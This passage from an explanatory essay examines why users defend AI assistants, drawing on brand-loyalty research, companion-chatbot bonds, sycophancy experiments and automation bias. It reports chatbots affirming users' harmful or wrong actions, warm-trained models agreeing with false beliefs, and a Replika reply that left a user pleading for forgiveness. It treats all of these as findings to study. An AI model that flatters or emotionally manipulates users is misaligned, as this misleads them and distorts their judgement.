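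The #keep4o campaigners rejected OpenAI's usage figure but embraced Lai's study, which is the double standard that Taber and Lodge describe. However, a campaigner can apply a double standard deliberately without being biased.

### When loyal customers turn on a brand

If a brand is part of who a customer is, its failures might also feel like a betrayal. Grégoire and Fisher made this case in a 2008 paper on how a company's best customers can become its worst enemies. *When love turns to hate* (Haas-Kotzegger, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2025) summarises Grégoire and Fisher's argument that loss and anger can escalate until once-loyal customers want to punish the company.

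Haas-Kotzegger and colleagues asked 149 people to name the brand of their latest fashion purchase and say how much they loved it. They then showed everyone an invented news article in which a factory making the brand's products had ignored fire-safety warnings and many workers had died in a fire. People who loved the brand more felt slightly more betrayed. Among participants who blamed the brand to an average degree, those who loved it one standard deviation more felt 0.15 standard deviations more betrayed. The researchers' figures imply that this difference was about 0.36 when blame was one standard deviation above average, and roughly zero when it was one standard deviation below.

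So love seems to increase anger mainly in customers who accept that the brand was at fault. Motivated reasoning can distort judgements of fault, which may be why some loyal customers become a brand's defenders and others its enemies. The study can't show anyone's love turning into hate, though, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting and no comparison group read something harmless. Love also mattered less than whether people found the fire personally relevant, which was associated with feeling 0.42 standard deviations more betrayed.

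The severity of the failure also matters. *Product recalls and the moderating role of brand commitment* (Germann, Grewal and colleagues, 2014) combined a laboratory experiment with an analysis of recall events, and found that committed customers reacted less negatively than others to minor recalls but more negatively to severe ones. *Moderators of the negativity effect* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2009) found that commitment to a retailer and identification with it softened the effect of moderately bad publicity, but not extremely bad publicity.

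The evidence is less clear on how loyal customers respond to unethical behaviour. White suggested to the news bureau that poor conditions in the factories that make iPhones could sever an Apple fan's connection with the brand. Lin (2012), in *The Nature and Effects of Consumer Identity Fusion in Consumer-Brand Relationships*, similarly found that people whose identity had merged with a brand protected the relationship less when the brand had wronged society than when it had wronged them personally. But Kerschbaumer and colleagues found considerable forgiveness among 237 people who were told that a well-known electronics brand had been accused of tampering with safety rules in its factories. Some also read a denial from the company, some read an apology, and the rest read no response. The more attached people were to the brand, the more they forgave it.

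Kerschbaumer and colleagues add that the company's response mattered only to the least attached participants. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the group had only 47 people, the result barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers did not test whether the groups differed. Forgiveness is also a poor sign of resistance to evidence, because people don't usually forgive a company for something they think it didn't do.

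Customers therefore tend to defend a brand when the failure is minor or they can plausibly blame somebody else, and to turn on it when the failure is severe and they hold the company responsible. Identity seems to strengthen both reactions. *A Coal in the Heart* (Johnson, Matear and Thomson, 2011) studied people who had stopped using a brand. Those for whom the brand had been personally important were more likely to retaliate, for example by spreading complaints or even by vandalism, than those who had trusted it and been satisfied with it but had never seen it as part of themselves. Some in the first group may retaliate even without a particular failure to avenge.

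The GPT-4o protesters defended the model while turning on OpenAI. ChatGPT's users could separate the model from the company that controlled it, whereas a Toyota driver would find it hard to love the car and hate Toyota for making it. They could then blame OpenAI for whatever went wrong, including changes it made for safety reasons.

### Does the account carry over to AI assistants?

The founding experiments on brand defence used ordinary consumer brands and all date from 2012 or earlier, at least ten years before ChatGPT. Applying their results to chatbots is an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two cases are.

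People who defend ordinary brands online have more varied motives than the identity account suggests. In *Beyond Strong Bonds*, Ammann, Giuffredi-Kähr and colleagues (2025) read 36,860 comments on Facebook pages about eight brands and found that 1,714 (4.7%) defended the brand. The share ranged from 1% for AT&T to about 10% for Tesla. More than half of the defences relied on emotion or personal experience, and about a fifth relied mainly on reasoned argument.

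The researchers then interviewed ten defenders. Some wanted to repay a company that had treated them well, and others enjoyed the fight. One admitted, "I just like to lecture people." Several said they stepped in only when they thought the criticism was unfair: "If the media has valid criticism, I'm the last person to say anything." A survey of 570 defenders confirmed that people who were very satisfied with a brand sometimes defended it without being strongly attached to it. A person's sense of what is unfair may be biased, so the interviews don't rule out motivated reasoning. But because people also defend brands for other reasons, defending ChatGPT on Reddit doesn't necessarily mean that someone sees it as part of who they are.

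AI assistants may also be less suited than other products to becoming part of someone's identity. Other people can see your shoes and your phone, but usually not which chatbot you use. Many people also switch between two or three assistants depending on the task, which would be odd if one of them expressed who they were. None of the most common reasons Wu found for keeping GPT-4o was about the user's own identity.

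On the other hand, an assistant contributes to things that people do take personally, such as their essays, code and professional reputation. Other people also judge them for using one. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) measured how harshly, in an experiment with 491 people from across the UK. Each participant had 40 pence, and could keep it or spend some of it to reduce a stranger's £1 bonus. Each penny spent reduced the bonus by five pence and gained the participant nothing. The strangers had earned their bonuses by correctly counting emojis in five grids, and some of them had been able to look up an AI model's answers.

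Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus, on average, when the stranger had no access to AI. They destroyed 14% if the stranger had used the AI's answer for one grid, rising steadily to 36% if the stranger had used it for all five. Participants also saw heavier users as lazier and less competent. They punished strangers who said they had not used AI slightly more than those they could see had not used it.

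Destroying 36% of a bonus cost the participant only about 7 pence. Half of the participants destroyed no more than a fifth of the bonus even when the stranger had used AI for every grid, so much of the average comes from a harsh minority. Counting emojis has no purpose except to require effort, so using AI for it may look worse than using AI to draft an email. Still, the experiment shows that some people will pay to punish a stranger for relying on AI.

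Because of this, criticism of AI can feel personal even to users who feel nothing for any particular brand. If people think that relying on a chatbot is lazy, users may take an article criticising chatbots to mean that they are foolish for using them. Regular users of AI also increased their punishments less steeply as the stranger's use rose. They may have been siding with people like themselves, or they may consider it normal to use AI. But Niszczota and Grützner studied the people who punish, and did not measure how users feel when someone criticises AI. The stigma also applies to AI in general, so it might lead people to defend all chatbots or keep quiet about using them, but it gives them little reason to prefer Claude to ChatGPT.

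Some critics in the GPT-4o dispute went further and insulted the users by calling them lonely and unloved. A theory of extended identity isn't needed to explain why people objected to that.

*When negative news fails to deter*, by Xue and colleagues, reports an "emotional shielding" effect, in which attachment to a brand weakens the link between seeing it as risky and being less willing to buy it. The evidence comes from a single questionnaire, which 189 Toyota owners and potential buyers in China completed in October 2025. The researchers asked them how risky they thought Toyotas were, how attached they felt, and whether they intended to buy one. Despite the title, they did not show anyone any news, so the study is not direct evidence that attachment protects people from bad news.

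Among people whose attachment was one standard deviation below the mean, each extra point of perceived risk on a five-point scale went with an intention to buy that was about 0.3 points lower. At average attachment there was almost no relationship. The study's coefficients imply that, at one standard deviation above the mean, each extra point of risk went with an intention that was 0.2 points higher. Taken literally, this means, strangely, that strongly attached customers were keener to buy a Toyota the more dangerous they thought it was. Xue and colleagues see this as a sign of how powerful attachment is. A more mundane explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, and so score highly on attachment, risk and intention.

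Even if attachment does protect against bad news, it protects customers' intention to buy rather than their beliefs about the product. The attached customers who thought Toyotas were risky had accepted the bad news, or at least its conclusion, and still planned to buy one. If the identity account were right, they should have found a reason to doubt the risk.

An experiment could test this account on AI users. Researchers would first measure how far participants regard an assistant as part of who they are. Half would then write about something else they value, before everyone saw accurate evidence that the assistant had failed and similar evidence about a rival. If loyal users resist such evidence because the assistant is part of their identity, those who did the writing should judge the two sets of evidence more evenly than those who did not. The writing should make little difference to people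 who doubt the evidence because the assistant has served them well for years.

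## The view that users protect a companion who agrees with them

Marcus minds criticism of his assistant because it reflects on him. People also resent criticism of a friend, even when it has nothing to do with them. On the companion account, some users defend an assistant in much the same way. Because it has comforted them, they think its critics are unfair to it, and they worry about losing it.

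Suppose Dana, the paralegal with a companion chatbot, quarrels with her sister about who should look after their mother. That night she tells the chatbot, and it replies that she has already done more than her share. The next morning a colleague sends her an article warning that companion chatbots flatter their users. If Dana believes the article, she has to ask whether the chatbot took her side because she was right or because it takes everyone's side, and she may even have to phone her sister. This gives her a motive to doubt the article that she would have even if nobody knew about the chatbot and she took no pride in using it.

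The two accounts lead to different predictions. If Dana is protecting a source of comfort, writing about her values should lower her resistance to evidence less than it would lower Marcus's, while a long talk with a friend might lower it more. She should also care much more about the particular chatbot she knows than about the company or the brand. The GPT-4o protests fit this last prediction, since many protesters loved the model and were furious with OpenAI.

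### From television hosts to chatbots

The idea that people can bond with someone who doesn't know them goes back to Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, who in 1956 described how radio and television hosts chatted to their audiences as if to friends. Viewers came to feel that they knew the host, and could become fond of him and loyal. Horton and Wohl called these relationships parasocial and stressed that they were one-sided, because the host controlled them and viewers could do little except stop watching.

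Fans who learn that a person they admire has behaved badly can stay loyal in more than one way. In *Tip of the Hat, Wag of the Finger* (2013), Bhattacharjee, Berman and Reed distinguished between people who excuse a public figure's conduct and people who condemn it but judge the performance separately ("he cheated on his wife, but he's still a great golfer"). They found that people could justify the second approach more easily. Only the first involves playing down the wrongdoing. Similarly, a user who says that a chatbot gives hopeless medical advice but got her through the winter has accepted the criticism and stayed loyal.

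Some researchers doubt that the term "parasocial", which has been used for bonds with television hosts, also fits bonds with chatbots. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* argues that a purely one-sided model cannot fully describe the relationship, because a chatbot replies at once, adapts to the user and can remember earlier conversations. But "one-sided" can mean either that the other party doesn't respond or that it doesn't care. Someone who thinks a chatbot doesn't care about the user could reasonably still call the bond parasocial, even though the chatbot responds.

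A chatbot's replies matter a great deal for loyalty, because users can put a criticism to the chatbot itself. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, interviewed 15 heavy users of Replika and 15 of ChatGPT. A 50-year-old woman had asked her Replika whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it should recommend that she delete the app. It answered that it wanted to go on holiday for a week or two. Although her doubt about the product was sensible, she was heartbroken by the reply, pleaded for forgiveness, and later erased the conversation from its memory. This is only one anecdote, but a television host could not have had that effect on a viewer who was wondering whether to switch off.

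### What heavy users feel and what they believe

Some of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed treated the chatbot as someone to look after. A 40-year-old woman asked, "What are my ethical obligations as a partner in the relationship?" One of her answers was to keep regular backups of her Replika's chats. A ChatGPT user aged about 23 doubted that the chatbot was alive but hesitated to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it".

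Yet many of them understood that they were talking to a program. A man of 52 called himself "married" to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it, but he described this as a "make-believe" world and was "not ready" to believe that it really had thoughts and emotions. Manoli and colleagues call this combination of deep feeling and withheld belief "bounded personhood". *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* reports that, of 52 emotionally involved users interviewed, 21 spoke of the AI as having a consciousness of its own and 14 acknowledged that it was a program running on data. Critics often tell such users that a chatbot is only software, but many of these users already believe this, so they aren't resisting evidence if they carry on as before.

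Manoli and colleagues surveyed 103 Replika users, who mostly want company, and 101 ChatGPT users, who mostly want help with tasks. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. On a scale from 0 to 10, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 on average, and ChatGPT users at 2.4. Replika users also scored much higher on affective trust, which means relying on the chatbot for support (d = 1.15). But the two groups scored almost the same on cognitive trust, which means trusting the chatbot's performance.

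The Replika users loved their chatbot far more than ChatGPT users loved theirs, but did not think it any more competent. This is some evidence against the claim that affection makes people overrate a chatbot's abilities. However, the two groups were rating different products. If Replika is less capable than ChatGPT, its users were generous to rate it as highly, and affection might explain why. Replika users were also less cautious about AI in general, though they may have been less cautious before they downloaded the app. Researchers would need to compare more and less attached users of the same chatbot to separate these possibilities.

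Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, come closer to this because everyone in their study used ChatGPT. They studied attachment style, a person's usual way of relating to people they are close to, which psychologists measure on two scales. People high in attachment anxiety fear abandonment and want a lot of reassurance, while people high in attachment avoidance dislike closeness and prefer to rely on themselves. The researchers, at the University of Washington, surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous fortnight, and analysed 19,930 short messages that participants had sent it.

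More anxious participants were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.40), for instance feeling understood by it and finding it easier to share personal struggles with it than with people. They also trusted its information more, while more avoidant participants trusted it less. Anxiety and avoidance together accounted for about 11% of the variation in trust, beyond the effects of age, gender and how often people used ChatGPT. More anxious participants also reported that ChatGPT had changed their behaviour more, but they were not significantly more worried about relying on it.

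These results suggest that the people most likely to want comfort from an assistant are also more inclined to believe it. The measures are limited, though. The questionnaire measured trust with a single statement, "I trust ChatGPT to provide accurate information for my needs." Of the three statements about changed behaviour, only one, about writing style, mentions taking ChatGPT's suggestions. For five of the six anxiety statements, agreement counts as a sign of anxiety, so a general habit of agreeing could account for some of these links, as with the Toyota questionnaire.

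The messages partly check the survey results, since a habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain how someone writes to ChatGPT. More anxious participants used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31) and referred to themselves more, though most of their messages were mundane. Of the 100 messages Wang and colleagues read from highly anxious users, 59 asked for technical or homework help and 13 were personal, including "Can you please love me?" So anxious people seem to bring some of their needs to a general-purpose assistant. But the study measured how participants feel about romantic partners, not how attached they are to ChatGPT.

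### The dispute over the word "attachment"

Psychologists disagree about whether anyone is attached to a chatbot in the technical sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They found that people's involvement varies widely.

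Attachment theory describes a whole pattern of behaviour towards a particular individual, including protest at separation. An adult who agrees that a chatbot is comforting has reported only a small part of this pattern. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* raises the more basic objection that the theory assumes a conscious human partner.

There is some evidence that users protest at separation. In the same 52 interviews, 33 people described bad reactions when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory, and 25 compared losing their shared history to grief or to separation from someone close. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) also describes a study in which some users grieved when a companion's personality changed. But the interviewers deliberately chose people who were emotionally involved with an AI, so the interviews show that such reactions happen, not how common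 they are among users.

Users can defend a chatbot without being attached to it in the technical sense, since people stand up for colleagues they merely like. But whether their bond counts as attachment may affect the reaction to expect when they hear bad news about the chatbot. Attachment theory holds that people seek out an attachment figure most when they are frightened. An alarming report about a chatbot could therefore send an attached user back to it for reassurance, while the same report might put off a user whose bond is more like fondness for a favourite programme.

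### How agreement makes people trust and return

Chatbots take the user's side, which seems likely to strengthen the user's bond with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots do this and how it affects people.

The researchers first gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three collections of prompts. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In all of these posts, readers had decided against the writer. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Another AI system then sorted the replies, and the researchers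 calculated the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

The models endorsed 51% of the condemned forum posters and 47% of the harmful acts. On the general advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was reported as 48% higher. Cheng and colleagues' widely circulated summary is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That 49% appears to be an average gap in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, more than twice the human rate.

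The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with an AI for eight turns. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and half to a model that disapproved of those actions. Participants whose AI agreed with them afterwards rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

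They also rated the flattering model's answers more highly, were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions, and trusted its competence and integrity 6% to 9% more. These differences are modest, but they came from a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read one reply to it. Whether the reply was warm and chatty or machine-like made no significant difference to how right they felt, and neither did whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but a flattering reply swayed them just as much.

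People swayed by flattery may not notice it. According to Cheng's university (Stanford, 2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language instead. One user had pretended to be unemployed for two years while dating a girlfriend, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants in the experiments often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who considered the model more objective were swayed more.

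Long experience of an assistant may mislead people who can't recognise flattery. Suppose a user is right in 70% of their quarrels and consults two advisers. One always agrees with the user, and so is right 70% of the time. The other judges each quarrel independently and is right 90% of the time. The better adviser will agree with the user when both are right (0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of quarrels) and when both are wrong (0.3 × 0.1 = 3%), or 66% of the time altogether. If the user marks the advisers against their own opinion, they will give the flatterer 100% and the better adviser 66%. As they discuss more quarrels, they will become surer that the flatterer is more trustworthy.

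Agreeing with users earns their protection only where they have nothing else to check the answers against. If an assistant wrongly agrees that a train leaves at 9:15, the user finds out at the station. If it agrees that the user was right in a quarrel with a sister, no later event shows the mistake so clearly, and such quarrels are a large part of what people discuss with a companion.

### Flattering compared with whom?

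Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is harmful. The persuasion researcher Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that whether it is harmful depends on what people would have done otherwise. The humans in the first part of Cheng and colleagues' study were strangers on the internet and advice columnists, and the disapproving AI in one experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people with a grievance instead talk to a partner or a friend, who may take their side even more readily than a chatbot does.

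Tappin accepts that the study is well designed to compare more and less sycophantic AI, but he disputes that this comparison shows that using sycophantic chatbots harms people. He makes the same point about loneliness, where the comparison can favour chatbots. In one experiment he describes, talking to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger. Watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts did not help. So users who defend a companion because it eases their loneliness may be right that it does.

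Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a similar objection in a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng wrote that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically", and that online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that no single human comparison is perfect because people use AI in so many roles. They compared AI with people who had no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as a neutral source. They add that paid online raters gave similar results, but concede that comparing AI with people close to the user might make the gap larger or smaller.

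That seems a fair defence of the 49% figure, but it doesn't answer Tappin's main point. If Dana's best friend would also have told her that she had done enough, the chatbot has not made the quarrel any worse. Tappin's objection weakens the claim of harm more than it weakens the companion account. The companion account depends on agreement making people trust an assistant and come back to it, and comparing two AIs makes sense for testing that.

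The experiments had no neutral condition, so participants might have preferred the flattering model only because the other model's replies were disapproving. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

### What happens over three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, tested a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). A language model wrote each neutral reply, and a second pass removed any validating language. In one of their studies, 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. So people prefer agreement even when a polite,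 impartial alternative is available, although nearly half chose one of the other two.

People who chose the sycophantic AI gave reasons that fit the companion account well. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

In the longest study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these AIs over three weeks or had none. The conversations were about personal matters in which the participant was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it from the start than people with the neutral AI did, and the feeling grew faster. It grew even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their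 lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. The difference from the neutral group was small (d = 0.19). Participants spent as much time with other people as before but were slightly less satisfied with it, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

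The sycophantic AI did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral AI did. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one. This suggests that part of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the disapproving AI making people contrite. However, the two teams measured slightly different things, since someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

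People who used the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, and they may well have meant it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health or careers later reported following its advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore support the companion account's claim that the bond grows because agreement makes people feel understood, and people come back to whatever makes them feel understood. But nobody in these experiments told participants that their AI had been flattering them or showed them a mistake it had made. Other researchers have studied errors, using an investment game with a friend-like chatbot, and warnings, using labels that alert users to sycophancy. Without evidence of that kind, it remains possible that people who feel understood by an assistant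 would stop using it as readily as anyone else once they learned it was unreliable.

### Why a warmer assistant may be wrong more often

Companies can also train a model to be warm, and this seems to affect more than its manner. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published in *Nature* the following year, tested this on five language models. They told an AI to rewrite ordinary answers in the warmer tone of a trusted friend, with reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but to preserve every factual detail. They then trained the models on the results.

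The warm models nevertheless had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks that included medical questions and conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone did not change how far a reply swayed people. Their experiment varied tone and verdict separately, so warm replies were no more likely than machine-like ones to take the user's side. In the warmth-training experiments, the models produced their own answers, and training them to sound friendlier also changed the content of those answers. A friendly manner may do little by itself to mislead people and still be a sign that the model will agree with them when it shouldn't.

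This matters for people who choose an assistant for its warmth, because they will often find its errors hard to spot. Someone who is miserable and convinced that a harmless symptom means cancer would probably notice if a chatbot coldly contradicted them. If it sympathises and agrees, they have no obvious reason to think it has failed, and may remember the conversation as a time it helped.

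## The view that heavy users have stopped checking, with or without affection

People also miss the errors of assistants they feel nothing for. Dana distrusts her work assistant, yet she pastes in its case summaries unread. The habit account holds that many heavy users are like her. When an assistant is usually right, checking its answers feels like a waste of time, so people check less and see fewer of its failures. Warnings about those failures then seem to apply to other people. This habit can look like loyalty. A colleague who checks as little as Dana but thinks better of the assistant might sincerely tell a critic that it has never let him down.

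### How few errors a user catches

If an assistant gets one answer in 50 wrong, a user who asks it 1,000 questions will receive about 20 wrong answers. If the user checks one answer in 20, chosen at random, they will catch one of those errors on average. About 36% of such users (0.95²⁰) will catch none.

Suppose a user has received 1,000 answers, checked a fair sample of 50, and found one error, which matches the true rate of one in 50. The user may well remember finding one error in 1,000 answers, which counts the 950 unchecked answers as correct. Errors then seem 20 times rarer than they are, and a critic who gives the true rate will seem to be exaggerating wildly.

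Checks that find no errors also encourage people to check less. This user has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of finding no errors in the first ten checks. If they then check only one answer in 100, they will check just eight of the remaining 800 answers. Those 800 answers contain about 16 errors, and the user will probably catch none of them.

Real users check answers that seem odd rather than checking at random, so they catch the more obvious mistakes. They also notice some failures, such as a deleted file, without checking. The habit account therefore works best for errors that look right and do no immediate damage, such as a wrong date in a report that nobody rereads.

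### Cockpits and control rooms

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before chatbots existed. They use the term "automation bias" when people follow a machine's advice without checking it enough and so miss its errors. Complacency, a closely related problem, means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because other tasks compete for the person's attention.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, which Skitka also describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flying task. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that told them when to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes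 but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have seen the errors by checking the gauges or map. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

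These students underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. So people can over-rely on a machine even when they exaggerate its faults, which is roughly Dana's position at work. The aid still helped somewhat, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

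Telling people to check had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka and colleagues had 144 students do the task alone or in pairs. They told some that they must verify every instruction, and showed some the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did working in pairs. Teaching students about the specific errors people make with such aids did reduce one kind of error. It cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

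That difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when the aid is silent. The same may be true of chatbots. A user who has learned to be careful might look up a dose the assistant recommends, but is less likely to wonder whether the assistant has left out a dangerous drug interaction.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, although students in a laboratory may care less about mistakes than pilots do. They also concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment suggests that the right training can reduce automation bias.

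Expertise does not seem to protect people from chatbots' errors either. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% used. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group's diagnostic scores were significantly lower. The other group saw error-free suggestions, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial also can't show whether it helped, only that physicians who took it still scored lower with flawed advice than with error-free advice.

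### Why people sometimes drop a machine after one mistake

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, that people give up on machines too easily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play admissions officers and predict from real applications how well business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions, each followed by the student's actual result. Others saw how accurate their own predictions were, or saw both or neither. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

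People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues found this pattern across five studies and call it algorithm aversion. They compare it to how drivers usually shrug off choosing a slow route to work, but may be reluctant to use their GPS again if it makes the same mistake.

If people always reacted like this, few AI assistants would have any loyal users. The two sets of experiments differ in how easily participants could see the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the right answer straight after each prediction, whereas Skitka's students had to look away from another task to find it. Dietvorst and colleagues also made participants choose between relying on the model for every prediction and not using it at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers report that people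 will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

People are therefore likely to turn against a machine when its mistakes are obvious and they have an alternative ready, and to overlook its mistakes when they are busy and the mistakes take effort to find. Everyday use of a chatbot mostly resembles the second case, because nobody marks the answers right or wrong and users can edit whatever they don't like. People also react to a chatbot's errors when those errors are obvious. In the investment game, they bid less for the assistant after it had failed.

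Showing users a clear error is one way to tell habit from the other explanations. A user who has merely stopped checking has no reason to defend the assistant, and should think less of it after seeing the error. If a loyal user understands the error and remains just as confident in the assistant, inattention can't explain that confidence.

### How often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a short lesson could make people more careful. They gave 36 Estonian school students, aged 18 or 19, eight maths puzzles with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution to each. Half the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 read only a general introduction.

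The students accepted 52% of the wrong solutions. Some of these contained visible mistakes. In one puzzle, four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old. ChatGPT's reasoning at one point made one of them 6, but 21 of the 36 students accepted its answer. Students who had read the full lesson accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% for the others, a statistically significant difference.

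Lessons may still work. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in over-reliance to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru acknowledge that the sample was small but doubt that a larger one would reveal a large effect. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that another AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru's lesson may have been too short, since students spent only about four minutes reading it.

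It is also unclear how much of the students' over-reliance came from a failure to check. When they rejected a wrong solution, they chose from four other answers and picked the right one only 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Many of them probably could not solve these puzzles, so even a student who studied ChatGPT's reasoning carefully might have accepted it because they had no better answer. Puppart and Aru blame fast thinking, because students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions. But those students also rejected more correct ones, so they seem to have been more sceptical in general, without being better at telling good solutions from bad.

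People don't always rely too much on AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for a quiz, counted 46 attempts in which they ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong, and only 13 in which they followed an incorrect one. It concludes that the students did not over-rely on AI. But these are counts, not rates, and if ChatGPT was right most of the time, the students had far more opportunities to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

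Other experiments have found much heavier reliance. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports one in which researchers deliberately used a model that usually got the questions wrong. People who could consult it answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. When the researchers paid for accuracy, the 9% rose to 16%, so lack of effort seems to explain only part of the problem. The article also cites research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted 80% of wrong AI answers and were more confident than people working without AI.

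The habit account says that people stop checking because a tool has earned their confidence. The experiment with the bad model fits poorly with this account, because that model had done nothing to earn confidence. Participants may have carried over a habit from better assistants, or they may just have found the answers plausible. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who have used assistants for years with people who have hardly used one.

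Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review this research and distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. They point out that doubt and checking are understudied. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have checked it badly, or may have doubted it without finding a better one. Most of the evidence that people have stopped checking therefore shows only that people accept wrong answers.

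Some of the studies they describe do suggest that the effort of checking matters. Linking to sources, which makes an answer easier to check, reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Adding an explanation, which makes an answer feel complete without making it much easier to check, increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people spot its errors in three fields, much as specific training helped Skitka's students.

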